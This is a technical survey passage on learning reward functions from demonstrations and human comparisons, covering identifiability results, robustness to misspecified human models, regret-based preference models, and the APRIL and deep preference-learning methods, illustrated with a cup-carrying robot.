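Observing the same reward in different circumstances can remove this ambiguity. If the analyst could learn the average reward for setting the cup down on each table (1 and 0), the equations 0.9u + 0.1t = 1 and 0.8u + 0.2t = 0 would have only the true solution, u = 2 and t = −8. The second equation adds information because the dynamics differ between the tables, which is also why transfer was unsafe.

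Cao and colleagues (2021) showed that two experts can reveal a shared reward up to a constant if their environments or discount factors differ in the right way. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a condition that a computer can check. The paper assumes maximum-entropy experts and a reward that depends on the state and action. One expert's policy then leaves the value of every state unknown. A second expert doubles the number of unknowns, but both sets of values must imply the same reward for every state and action.

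With 1,000 states and 5 actions, this gives 2,000 unknowns and 5,000 equations. The equations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

rank(M) = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states and M has a block of rows (I − γ₁T₁ₐ, I − γ₂T₂ₐ) for each action a. Here I is the identity matrix, γ₁ and γ₂ are the experts' discount factors, and T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ list the transition probabilities for that action in their two environments. The rank counts the independent equations, so it must be 1,999 in this example. If the experts work on identical tables with the same discount factor, the two halves of M are the same and the rank is only 1,000. The extra expert has added nothing.

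A patient expert and an impatient one with the same transition table can sometimes be enough to identify the reward. But no number of experts is enough if the state includes something that evolves on its own, such as the weather. A bonus for sunshine changes no decision in any of their environments, so nobody can detect it from behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless unless the robot can control something the experts could not influence. Rolland and colleagues also warn that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, and they derive a separate condition for approximate estimates.

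Assumptions about the reward, such as the short list of features described earlier, can take the place of extra experts. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that may change during a task, which adds a new ambiguity at every step. They offer two ways to limit it:

- *Sparsity:* the reward changes only rarely. Their algorithm starts at the end of the task and works backwards, extending each stretch until no constant reward can explain it. This finds the smallest possible number of changes, exactly and in polynomial time.
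- *Low rank:* the rewards at all times are weighted sums of a few features, which the method doesn't know in advance. Finding the smallest number of features is hard, so they solve an easier convex approximation.

Sparsity, the assumption that the reward changes only rarely, would suit a waiter who hurries while guests are waiting and then switches to working quietly. If the waiter instead slowed down gradually during the evening, the algorithm would still return an explanation with as few changes as possible, but its sudden switches would come from the assumption rather than from the waiter's behavior.

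### Choosing a policy for the worst case

When there are no more experts to watch and no trustworthy assumptions to add, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest making a decision that is acceptable under every reward that fits the data. They object that the test of Skalse and colleagues is often hard to carry out and gives only a yes or no. Two fitting rewards may lead to different policies that are almost equally good, and the data would still fail the test.

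Their alternative starts with a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad decision x would be if r were the true reward. For a robot that needs a policy, the loss is the return it gives up compared with the best policy. The robust choice minimises the largest loss over the set F of fitting rewards:

choose x to minimise max L(r, x) over all r in F.

Suppose returns on the blocked table must lie between 0 and 10. The optimal expert's recordings show only that passing over the laptop and dropping the cup both return less than 10. If the robot always chooses one of them, it could lose almost 10. If it flips a fair coin, its expected loss is at most 5. The coin flip is the robust choice, but nobody would want to deploy such a robot, and a possible expected loss of 5 means the data are inadequate for this use. One reliable judgement that dropping the cup is worse than passing over the laptop would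 reduce that loss to zero.

Lazzati and Metelli also built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the narrower problem of estimating how much more return one policy earns than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences possible among rewards that fit the data, then reports their midpoint. This estimate can be off by at most half the gap between the two.

One test of the algorithm used a simulated person, Alice, who values three kinds of object along a three-lane road. The algorithm received six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons. Across the rewards that fit this feedback, the difference in value between two policies ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary reward that fit could have led to an error of about 1.64. The range includes both positive and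 negative numbers, so the feedback had not settled which policy Alice preferred, and a method that returned a single reward would not have shown this.

This caution lets unlikely rewards determine the decision, because the method ignores how likely each fitting reward is. Its guarantee also holds only if the true reward is in the set. To construct the set, Rob-ReL can use the fairly weak assumption that the expert's return is within a stated distance of the best possible return. A larger distance makes the assumption safer but admits more rewards. If the expert falls short by more than that distance, the set may exclude the true reward, and the actual result could be worse than the reported worst case.

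### When the expert is not the planner assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what behaviour can reveal about an expert's reward without assumptions about how the expert makes decisions. They describe a person as a reward and a *planner*, any rule that turns a reward into a policy. Behaviour reveals only the policy. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

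A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and show that it does not help. An expert who always carries the cup around the table might be:

- a capable planner who wants the cup to arrive dry;
- a planner who ignores rewards and always goes around, with a reward of zero everywhere;
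- a planner who looks only one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does;
- a planner who tries to get the lowest return, with a reward for spills and broken laptops.

Any pair of planner and reward that fits the expert's policy must contain enough information to produce that policy. Given the policy, a short program can produce the pair with zero reward or the pair that rewards whatever the expert does, so these two are almost as simple as any explanation can be. The pair whose planner minimizes return is the sensible pair with both parts reversed, so its program is only a few instructions longer. Watching the expert on more tables does not help, because the reversed pair leads to the same choices there.

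Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible explanation is much more complex than these alternatives, because it has to specify which human habits count as errors. This is a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of their argument, because a description of human goals and biases could be long and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour. The problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. A reward and its negative are about equally simple, so choosing the simplest explanation can't rule out the wrong sign, and a robot that gets the sign wrong does the worst thing possible.

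In practice, IRL methods do assume a planner, so it matters how wrong that planner can be. Skalse and Abate call a model of the expert robust to an error if an algorithm using it still learns a reward equivalent to the true one, which means a reward with the same optimal policies or, more strictly, the same ranking of all policies. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), they report that the optimal-expert model is highly sensitive to errors, the softmax model tolerates at least moderate ones, and the maximum-entropy model lies between the two.

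The softmax model treats the accidents of the expert with slippery fingers as choices, so it yields a reward that wrongly ranks dropping the cup above carrying it over the laptop. This error is tolerable on the original table, where going around the laptop is still the best option under the inferred reward and the robot behaves perfectly. On the blocked table, the robot can't go around, so it drops the cup.

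None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition dynamics. Skalse and Abate find the result for the discount factor more surprising, since researchers often choose its value somewhat arbitrarily. For example, a waiter can take a quick tip of 6 now or do a careful carry that earns 10 one step later. With a true discount factor of 0.9, the careful carry is worth 9, and an analyst can infer the gap of 3 from how often the waiter chooses each option. An analyst who knows about the 6 but assumes a discount factor of 0.5 would wrongly infer that the careful carry earns 18, because 0.5 × 18 − 6 = 3.

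If the robot also plans with a discount factor of 0.5, the two errors cancel and it behaves correctly. But when the careful carry takes two steps, the errors no longer cancel, and the robot takes the tip because it values the carry at 4.5 instead of its true value of 8.1. Switching to the correct discount factor doesn't repair the reward. If the carry takes eight steps, the robot values it at 7.7 instead of 4.3 and chooses the carry, whereas the waiter would have taken the tip.

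The analyst can also be wrong about which options the expert had. If the waiter never noticed a safer route, the algorithm may infer that he dislikes it. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors are sometimes catastrophic.

### People who discount inconsistently

When the expert is a person, both the assumed discount factor and the assumed form of discounting may be wrong. Standard IRL uses exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Psychologists often find that *hyperbolic* discounting, which divides it by 1 + kt for some constant k, fits people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. With k = 1, the full plan is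 worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it seems worth doing. Once the person has joined, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home, which has a reward of 0, looks better.

The same reward can produce three behaviours, depending on how a person handles this conflict. A *resolute* person joins and exercises as planned. A *naïve* person joins but then goes home instead of exercising. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and never joins. An algorithm that assumes exponential discounting would have to infer that the naïve person likes paying for a membership and not using it.

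Knowing the correct type of planner does not fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate study softmax versions of all three types, in tasks that always end after a limited number of steps. They show that for almost any such task, and any true reward, some other reward produces identical behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the person's discounting over the first step matches the exponential rate. A robot meant to help people carry out their long-term plans, instead of repeating their lapses, therefore needs evidence beyond their behaviour.

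### How much has to be assumed about people

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a small set of the assumptions people share would be enough to learn their goals. People must share some assumptions that do not come from observation alone, because they routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That still permits the reversed planner, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the researcher already knows the reward in some of the tasks. They then trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning and worked backwards through it to find the unknown rewards.

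In simulated navigation tasks where the demonstrator had biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong one. But the network only approximated planning, and its errors hurt the inferred reward far more than learning the bias helped. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person often worked better. This result reflects the limits of the networks used in 2019 and does not prove that the assumptions are too weak. The researchers recommended combining learned models with known facts about human biases.

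Researchers can also build particular biases into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred preferences, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting together from movements on a small grid. Several explanations often fitted the same few actions, so their method gave each explanation a probability. The method captured the range of explanations that human volunteers gave for the same behaviour.

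Biases can even make a reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) argues that the particular way in which people are irrational carries information about what they want. In the gym example, suppose the analyst knows the costs of joining and exercising but not the benefit, B. If someone joins and exercises, the analyst learns only a lower bound on B. If a naïve hyperbolic discounter joins and then goes home, the analyst learns an upper bound too. Joining implies that −1 − 8 + B/3 is above 0, so B is more than 27, and going home implies that −16 + B/2 is below 0, so B is less than 32. Both bounds are close to the true value of 30. This works only if the analyst has the right model of the lapse. Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming rationality can produce worse estimates than ignoring the behaviour.

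## What comparisons between trajectories reveal

An optimal expert always carries the cup around the table, for a return of 10, so we can't learn from watching one whether passing over the laptop (4) is better than dropping the cup (0). We can instead film a robot making both mistakes and ask the expert which clip is better. The expert picks the laptop clip, which rules out every reward that ranks the drop above the laptop route, such as one that gives 10 for going around, 0 for passing over the laptop and 4 for the drop. On the blocked table, where the robot can't go around, this ranking is all it needs to choose the better route.

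A softmax expert's demonstrations contain the same information, but it accumulates slowly. With an inverse temperature of 0.5, the expert passes over the laptop in 471 of 10,000 carries and drops the cup in 64. Only these 535 carries help to rank the two mistakes, and 88% of them favour the laptop route. If the expert answers questions with the same inverse temperature, the chance that they correctly prefer the laptop clip is

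1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × (4 − 0))) = 0.88.

The figures match because the odds between two options in a softmax choice don't depend on the other options. For ranking the two mistakes, one question is therefore as informative as about 19 carries. The advantage grows with the expert's skill, because a better expert makes fewer mistakes to learn from but answers the question more reliably.

### Why comparisons can narrow the reward further

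*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proved a general result for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features the designer lists in advance. Suppose the features are "the cup arrives", with weight w₁, and "the cup passes over the laptop", with weight w₂. Carrying the cup around the laptop then returns w₁, carrying it over the laptop returns w₁ + w₂, and dropping it returns 0. The true weights are w₁ = 10 and w₂ = −6.

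An expert who always goes around shows that w₁ is at least 0 and w₂ is at most 0. On a graph of the two weights, the pairs that fit this behavior fill one quadrant. If the expert also prefers the laptop clip to the drop, then w₁ + w₂ must be at least 0, which cuts the quadrant in half.

The proof extends this picture to any number of features. Write Φ(ξ) for the discounted total of each feature along a trajectory ξ. A judgement that ξ is better than ξ′ requires the weights w to satisfy

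w · (Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0.

A demonstration of an optimal trajectory amounts to many such judgements, because that trajectory must be at least as good as every other from the same starting state. The set of all possible comparisons also includes others, such as those between two poor trajectories. The rewards consistent with all comparisons are therefore a strict subset of those consistent with demonstrations.

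The proof relies on unlimited data and perfect answers, as well as linear rewards. Larian and colleagues also assume that at least one comparison has an answer that the demonstrations don't already imply. If the robot could only go around or drop the cup, for example, the two sets would be identical.

Two further conditions are easier to overlook. The first is that no two optimal trajectories tie. If two trajectories are equally good and the expert uses both, the demonstrations show the tie. The proof's comparisons include only pairs with a clear winner, so they omit it. Letting people answer "equally good" would fix this.

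The second is that each action has only one possible outcome. When an optimal expert chooses a gamble over a safe option, the choice shows that the gamble's average result is better, which a ranking of the individual outcomes doesn't show. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) gives an earlier result for rankings of whole policies, which already average over chance. That result is weaker in another way, because it shows only that a complete ranking leaves no more ambiguity about the reward than the optimal policy does.

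With little data, demonstrations can be the better choice. Larian and colleagues gave a simulated learner on a small grid five pieces of feedback, all of one type, and demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards. Each demonstration compares the expert's action with every alternative in every state visited, while a comparison adds a single inequality. The learner needed 15 to 20 comparisons to narrow the weights about as far as demonstrations did.

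Ranking several trajectories is more efficient because a ranking of six contains 15 pairwise comparisons. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), a simulated judge ranked trajectories generated by random actions. With only two trajectories, the learned reward was much worse than one learned from the same number of optimal demonstrations, but with more than five it was as good or slightly better.

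The choice of clips also matters. In another of Larian and colleagues' simulations, the main thing to learn was how bad it is to touch lava. Randomly chosen pairs rarely differed in whether the robot touched lava, so many of the questions were wasted.

### Why mistakes reveal the size of a difference

Suppose the true returns might be either 10, 4 and 0 or 10, 7 and 0. The order is the same, so a judge who never makes mistakes gives the same answers in both cases. A judge with an inverse temperature of 0.5 does not:

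| Question | Chance of a correct answer if returns are 10, 4, 0 | Chance of a correct answer if returns are 10, 7, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Around the table or over the laptop? | 95% | 82% |
| Over the laptop or drop the cup? | 88% | 97% |
| Around the table or drop the cup? | 99% | 99% |

If p is the chance of a correct answer and β is the inverse temperature, the difference in return between the two trajectories is ln(p / (1 − p)) / β. With β = 0.5, an accuracy of 88% implies a difference of about 4, and 97% implies about 7. Answers that are always correct show only which trajectory has the higher return, because p is 1 whatever the size of the difference.

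The size of the difference between returns matters when the robot has to take a chance. Suppose someone moves a chair so that the arm gets around the table half the time and otherwise drops the cup. Trying to go around is now worth 5 on average, which is better than the laptop route if that route's return is 4, but worse if it is 7. Skalse and colleagues found that many kinds of data, including optimal demonstrations and noisy comparisons, are sufficient for finding the best policy in a fixed environment, but perfect comparisons are not.

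Even perfect answers can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the laptop route returns 7 and one robot always takes it, while a second robot tries to go around and succeeds 60% of the time, for an average return of only 6. If a perfect judge compares one run from each, the second robot wins 60% of the time. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) contains a similar example and considers judges who instead compare the average return of several runs. With five runs from each robot, the second robot wins only about 34% of the time.

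*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. Two people may agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about which model is better overall, because they care about different prompts. Asking how much they would pay for the better response to each prompt can reveal this difference.

Learning sizes from mistakes takes a lot of data. If we ask about the laptop and the drop 100 times, we expect 12 wrong answers if the laptop route returns 4, and 3 wrong answers if it returns 7. The mistakes also have to be independent, but a person who sees the same two clips again will probably repeat the first answer, so in practice an algorithm has to combine answers about many different pairs.

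The algorithm also needs the right model of people's mistakes. Suppose one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. People would then choose going around over dropping the cup 94.4% of the time instead of 99.3%, and an algorithm that didn't allow for the random answers would infer a reward difference of 5.65 instead of 10.

An unknown inverse temperature matters less if it is the same for every question, because it then affects only the scale of the reward and not which gamble is best. The problem is harder when some clips are more difficult to judge than others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each option its own noise level and proves that comparisons alone can't determine both the rewards and the noise. It proposes adding data on how likely each option is to exceed two fixed standards of quality.

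*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that when several people compare clips and nobody knows how reliable each person is, their answers determine the reward only up to a constant, a scale and a sign. Honest judges with one reward produce the same data as judges who have the opposite reward and always try to pick the worse clip. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem with demonstrations. With comparisons, one judge known to be honest is enough to settle the sign.

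### Segments, full trajectories and lotteries

What comparisons reveal also depends on whether people see short segments or full trajectories. Skalse and colleagues worked out the cases below, assuming unlimited data and a person who judges by total discounted reward. They model noisy answers with the softmax formula and a known inverse temperature. In every case, the rewards for steps that can't happen remain unknown.

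| What the person compares | What noisy answers determine | What perfect answers determine |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | The exact reward for every possible step (Theorem 3.8) | At best, the reward up to scale; at worst, only the order and sign of the rewards for single steps (Theorem 3.10) |
| Full trajectories | The reward up to potential shaping (Theorem 3.9) | At most, the reward up to potential shaping and scale (Theorem 3.11) |
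| Lotteries over full trajectories | No theorem | The reward up to potential shaping and scale (Theorem 3.12) |

*Noisy comparisons of segments.* The proof compares a one-step segment with an empty segment, whose total reward is zero. In the example of the cup near the edge of the table, the true reward is 2 if the cup stays upright and −8 if it topples. With an inverse temperature of 0.5, a person prefers the upright cup to the empty segment 73% of the time and the toppled cup to the empty segment 1.8% of the time. From these figures, the formula recovers the rewards 2 and −8.

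A softmax expert's demonstrations could not separate these two rewards, but comparisons between clips can, because each clip includes the outcome. So given how often cups topple on a new table, the robot can calculate the average reward there without watching anyone use that table. It still can't determine the reward for pressing against a chair if no clip shows that.

*Noisy comparisons of full trajectories* leave potential shaping undetermined, as long as every starting state has the same potential. The earlier bonus for getting halfway around the table cancels out over a complete carry, so only a clip that stops halfway would reveal it. This shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, so the learned reward should still transfer to a new table if every step there was also reachable on the old one.

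How much perfect comparisons reveal about segments depends on the environment. If the discount factor is 0.9 and a person is indifferent between one step with a large reward and two consecutive steps with a reward of 1 each, the large reward must be 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 times the small one. In an environment without such ties or other useful combinations, perfect comparisons may reveal little about how large the rewards are. For full trajectories, Skalse and colleagues proved only a lower bound on the ambiguity, and some environments have more.

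*Lotteries.* We can also learn how much better one trajectory is than another by asking people to compare gambles. For example, we could offer a choice between passing over the laptop for certain and a gamble that goes around it with probability q and otherwise drops the cup. A person who judges by average return will start to prefer the gamble at q = 0.4 if the laptop route returns 4, and at q = 0.7 if it returns 7. Such answers rank every policy correctly, because a policy is a lottery over trajectories. However, many people avoid risk. If someone only accepts the gamble above q = 0.6, we will infer a return of 6 for the laptop route even if the true return is 4.

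The strongest result in the table, for noisy comparisons of segments, depends on comparing segments of different lengths, but real interfaces usually show clips of equal length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem this creates. If the true reward is −1 for each step until the cup arrives, adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the total for both clips in a pair by the same amount, so the predicted answers don't change. But the robot now earns 1 for every step it delays, so it never delivers the cup.

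Knox and colleagues found that learning failed badly in their experiments unless they corrected for this problem. A common solution is to make every attempt last the same number of steps, so the added constant no longer affects which policy is best.

### Whether people judge by summed reward

All of these theorems assume that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues give an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car about to crash escapes with a scrape. The second clip has the lower total reward because of the scrape, but most people would probably prefer it.

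Their alternative is that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of optimal ones. Let V*(s) be the best expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) the Q value of action a there, as before. The regret of a segment is

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

where the sum runs over the steps in the segment. The model puts this into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the total reward, with lower regret counting as better.

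For example, suppose the arm is five steps from delivering the cup, each step has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. Clip A moves the cup two steps closer, and clip B moves it two steps further away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer each clip 50% of the time. Clip A has a regret of 0. Clip B has a regret of 4, because delivery will take nine steps in total (the two already taken and seven more) instead of five. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer clip A 98% of the time.

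If people do judge by regret, their comparisons are enough to find the optimal policies, even if they never make mistakes. Knox and colleagues prove this by noting that optimal segments have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the segments people rank highest are exactly the optimal ones.

Even perfect answers can fail when they are based on summed reward. The paper's example is a choice between a safe option that pays 0 and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who judges by summed reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their answers don't show whether to gamble. Someone who judges by regret ranks both outcomes of the gamble above the safe option when the prize is 11, and below it when the prize is 9.

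The regret of each action is the same information that a softmax expert's behaviour reveals, so learning from it leaves the same ambiguities about the reward. For example, someone who judges the decision to put a cup near the edge of a table will give the same verdict whether or not the cup topples. A reward learned from such verdicts may fail on a table where the cup is more or less likely to topple.

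The regret model also assumes that the person knows the dynamics well enough to recognise an optimal action. *SP3O* uses a model between the two, which assumes that people learn some of the dynamics from the clips and use them to guess what would happen next.

To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a simple game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and paid a small cost for most moves. After excluding people who seemed not to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. They measured each model's average misfit, as defined earlier for the Bradley–Terry model:

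| Model | Average misfit | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. This is partly because people could answer "same", and no model of this kind can do better than a coin flip on those answers. A separate analysis gives clearer evidence against summed reward. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

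The regret model also learned better rewards from small amounts of data. With 18 to about 90 answers, it led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model did. With 181 or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies. These figures include a second batch of clips that the researchers chose to help the summed-reward model, which without them did worse than choosing moves at random.

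The game was small and deterministic, and the participants had learned its rewards in advance. People judging a complicated robot may be worse at recognising optimal actions, which would weaken the case for the regret model. The result still led later researchers to build algorithms on that model, including some that learn a policy without fitting a reward.

We can avoid choosing between the models by showing full trajectories. If two trajectories start in the same state, end in the same state and have no randomness, both models predict the same answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses full trajectories for this reason. However, people have to watch more video for each answer, and we don't learn which part of the trajectory they liked.

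### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Instead of changing the model to fit people, we could change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the same delivery game. They wanted to change how people used the reward when comparing clips, without changing what people valued. They tried three approaches:

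- *Showing the numbers.* People saw each clip's summed reward or regret beside it. This is impractical for real tasks, because calculating the numbers requires the unknown reward.
- *Training.* People learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it to compare clips.
- *Rewording the question.* Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people had to say which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage summed reward. Others had to say which reflected better decision-making, to encourage regret.

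The table compares each approach with a control group.

| Approach | Target model | Did answers move towards the model? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
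| Training in a different game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Summed reward | Slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

People's answers can clearly be influenced, but the evidence that this improves the learned rewards is weaker. Each group in the training and rewording experiments had only nine or ten people, and the researchers judged the last column from graphs, without a statistical test. When people trained in a different game, the regret group's learned reward improved even though their answers had not moved closer to the regret model, so the improvement must have had another cause, possibly chance.

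Training people to use summed reward in the delivery game had the opposite result. Their answers matched the model better, but the learned reward got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that summed-reward comparisons leave out. Making people follow a model more closely doesn't help if answers that fit the model can't identify a good reward.

Regret was harder to teach. People who learned it in the delivery game and then moved to a spaceship game reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. They also had less room to improve, because people in the control group already answered roughly as the regret model predicts.

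Another experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random location, so that a good decision could have a bad outcome. The researchers asked one group which path they would prefer to start with, hoping the group would judge each clip by its rewards and where the van ended up. Instead, the question moved their answers significantly towards judging by regret. Anyone who rewords a question should therefore test the new wording.

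Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of answer. In the cup task with the badly placed chair, we could first ask people to compare the outcomes of individual runs. Their answers would show that getting around is better than passing over the laptop and that both are better than a drop. We could then ask whether trying to go around was a better decision than passing over the laptop. If people say it was, the laptop route must be worth less than 5. We could not learn this from answers about outcomes alone, even perfect ones.

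## Teaching by comparison when nobody can demonstrate the task

A person who can judge the cup task can usually perform it too, but nobody can write the reward or demonstrate the behaviour for the robot swarms mentioned earlier. Akrour and colleagues also ruled out using a simulator, because it would be too slow and inaccurate for a swarm. However, a person can watch twenty small robots try to gather in one part of an arena and say whether they did better than last time. The APRIL algorithm learns only from these comparisons.

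### The APRIL loop

APRIL repeats five steps:

1. *Show a behaviour.* The robots carry out a candidate policy while the person watches the whole run.
2. *Collect a judgement.* The person says whether this run was better than the best one so far.
3. *Update the scoring function.* The algorithm adjusts its scores to agree with all the judgements.
4. *Choose the next behaviour.* It looks for a policy that is worth showing, given those scores.
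5. *Stop or repeat.* The loop continues until the person is satisfied with the best run.

A person compares each new run with the best so far and keeps the better one, so if they judge correctly, the run they keep is never worse than the previous best. They may still replace a better policy with a mediocre one that happened to produce one good run.

APRIL scores a run from a description of what the robots do. It groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters, which nobody has to design or name, and records the fraction of time spent in each. The policy's parameters would be a poor description, because a tiny change to a neural network can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, which changes everything that follows.

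Suppose three clusters happen to correspond to being near another robot, on open floor and against a wall. In run 1, the robots spend 20%, 50% and 30% of their time in them. In run 2, they spend 50%, 40% and 10%, and the person prefers run 2. The score of a run u is w · u, a weighted sum of these fractions. Each judgement adds a constraint on the weights:

w · u(better) − w · u(worse) ≥ 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0.

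The preferred run should lead by at least 1. The slack ξ allows a smaller lead, or even the wrong order, at a price. Among all the possible weights, APRIL chooses those that minimise

F(w) = ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ,

where C is the price of slack, set to 100 in the experiments. This is a maximum-margin rule, like Ng and Russell's, but the constraints come from the person's rankings instead of from an expert's trajectory. In the example, the weights come out at 2.14, −0.71 and −1.43. Run 2 then scores 0.64 and run 1 scores −0.36, exactly 1 apart.

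### Choosing the next behaviour

APRIL chooses a policy by estimating how good the best run will be once the person has answered. Simply choosing the policy with the highest score would not favor trying anything new, because a cluster that no run has visited has a weight of zero. An earlier version of the method addressed this by adding a bonus for being different from past runs.

For each candidate run x, it fits the weights twice. One fit assumes that x will beat the current best run b, giving weights w⁺. The other assumes that x will lose, giving w⁻. The value of showing x is

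(w⁺ · x) / F(w⁺) + (w⁻ · b) / F(w⁻).

If x wins, the person keeps x, so the first term uses x's score. If x loses, they keep b. Dividing by F roughly weights each answer by its probability, since an answer that fits easily with the earlier judgements has a small F. A policy's value is the average over several of its runs.

Two candidates in the swarm example show how this works:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
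|---|---|---|
| Time near others, on open floor, at a wall | 70%, 20%, 10% | 10%, 30%, 60% |
| F if the candidate wins | 6.25 | 33.3 |
| F if the candidate loses | 39.6 | 3.57 |
| Value of showing it | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Under the rule, A is about six times as likely to win as to lose, and B is about nine times as likely to lose as to win, so APRIL shows A.

An exact calculation is impractical because it would average over every set of weights that fits the judgements. In an artificial test with 10 to 100 features, Akrour and colleagues found that their shortcut came close to an estimate based on 10,000 sampled sets of weights. As the number of features grew, the shortcut became less accurate and its advantage over choosing at random shrank.

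### How APRIL compared with inverse reinforcement learning

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL in two small simulations, not on a swarm. In one, the policy sets a cancer patient's drug dose each month, where a higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic. A simulated expert preferred the run with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months. In the other, called mountain car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The simulated expert preferred the run that reached the top sooner or, if neither reached it, the run that came closer.

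IRL received an expert trajectory at the start, and APRIL received only judgements. The results are averages over 101 runs.

| Task | IRL found the optimal policy | APRIL caught up |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | At the 2nd iteration | After about 15 judgements |
| Mountain car | After about 7 iterations | After about 15 judgements |

CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, never caught up on either task within the iterations tested. IRL probably needed longer on mountain car because the recording stops when the car reaches the top, so the goal never appears in the description of the run. IRL has to learn instead that being anywhere else is bad.

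The two columns count different kinds of iteration. An IRL iteration fits a new reward and solves a reinforcement learning problem in a simulator, without asking the expert anything, while an APRIL iteration uses one human answer. In total, IRL needs one good demonstration from the expert, and APRIL needs about 15 yes-or-no answers. IRL takes less of the expert's effort if someone can give the demonstration, but if nobody can, giving 15 answers is very little work.

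15 may not be enough for a swarm, because both tasks have only two state variables and one control, and the simulated experts never made a mistake. The researchers added noise to the patient's response in the cancer task, but not to the experts' judgements.

### Fitting a reward with deep networks

Christiano and colleagues took the same approach to simulated robots with many joints, and to Atari games seen as raw images. They replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that gives a reward to every step, and they replaced whole runs with clips of 1 to 2 seconds. Three processes run at the same time:

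- The policy acts, and reinforcement learning improves it using the current reward.
- The software picks pairs of clips from the resulting behaviour, and a person compares them.
- The reward network adjusts to fit all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry model.

The person can also answer "tie", which counts as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which removes the pair from the data. Comparisons don't determine the level or the scale of the reward, so the algorithm rescales it to a fixed average and spread before training the policy.

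People have to keep comparing clips during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points in the game Pong but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. The reward network had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and nobody compared clips of the later rallies. In the robotics tasks, the researchers therefore collected a quarter of the comparisons on clips from the untrained policy and the rest at a gradually falling rate during training.

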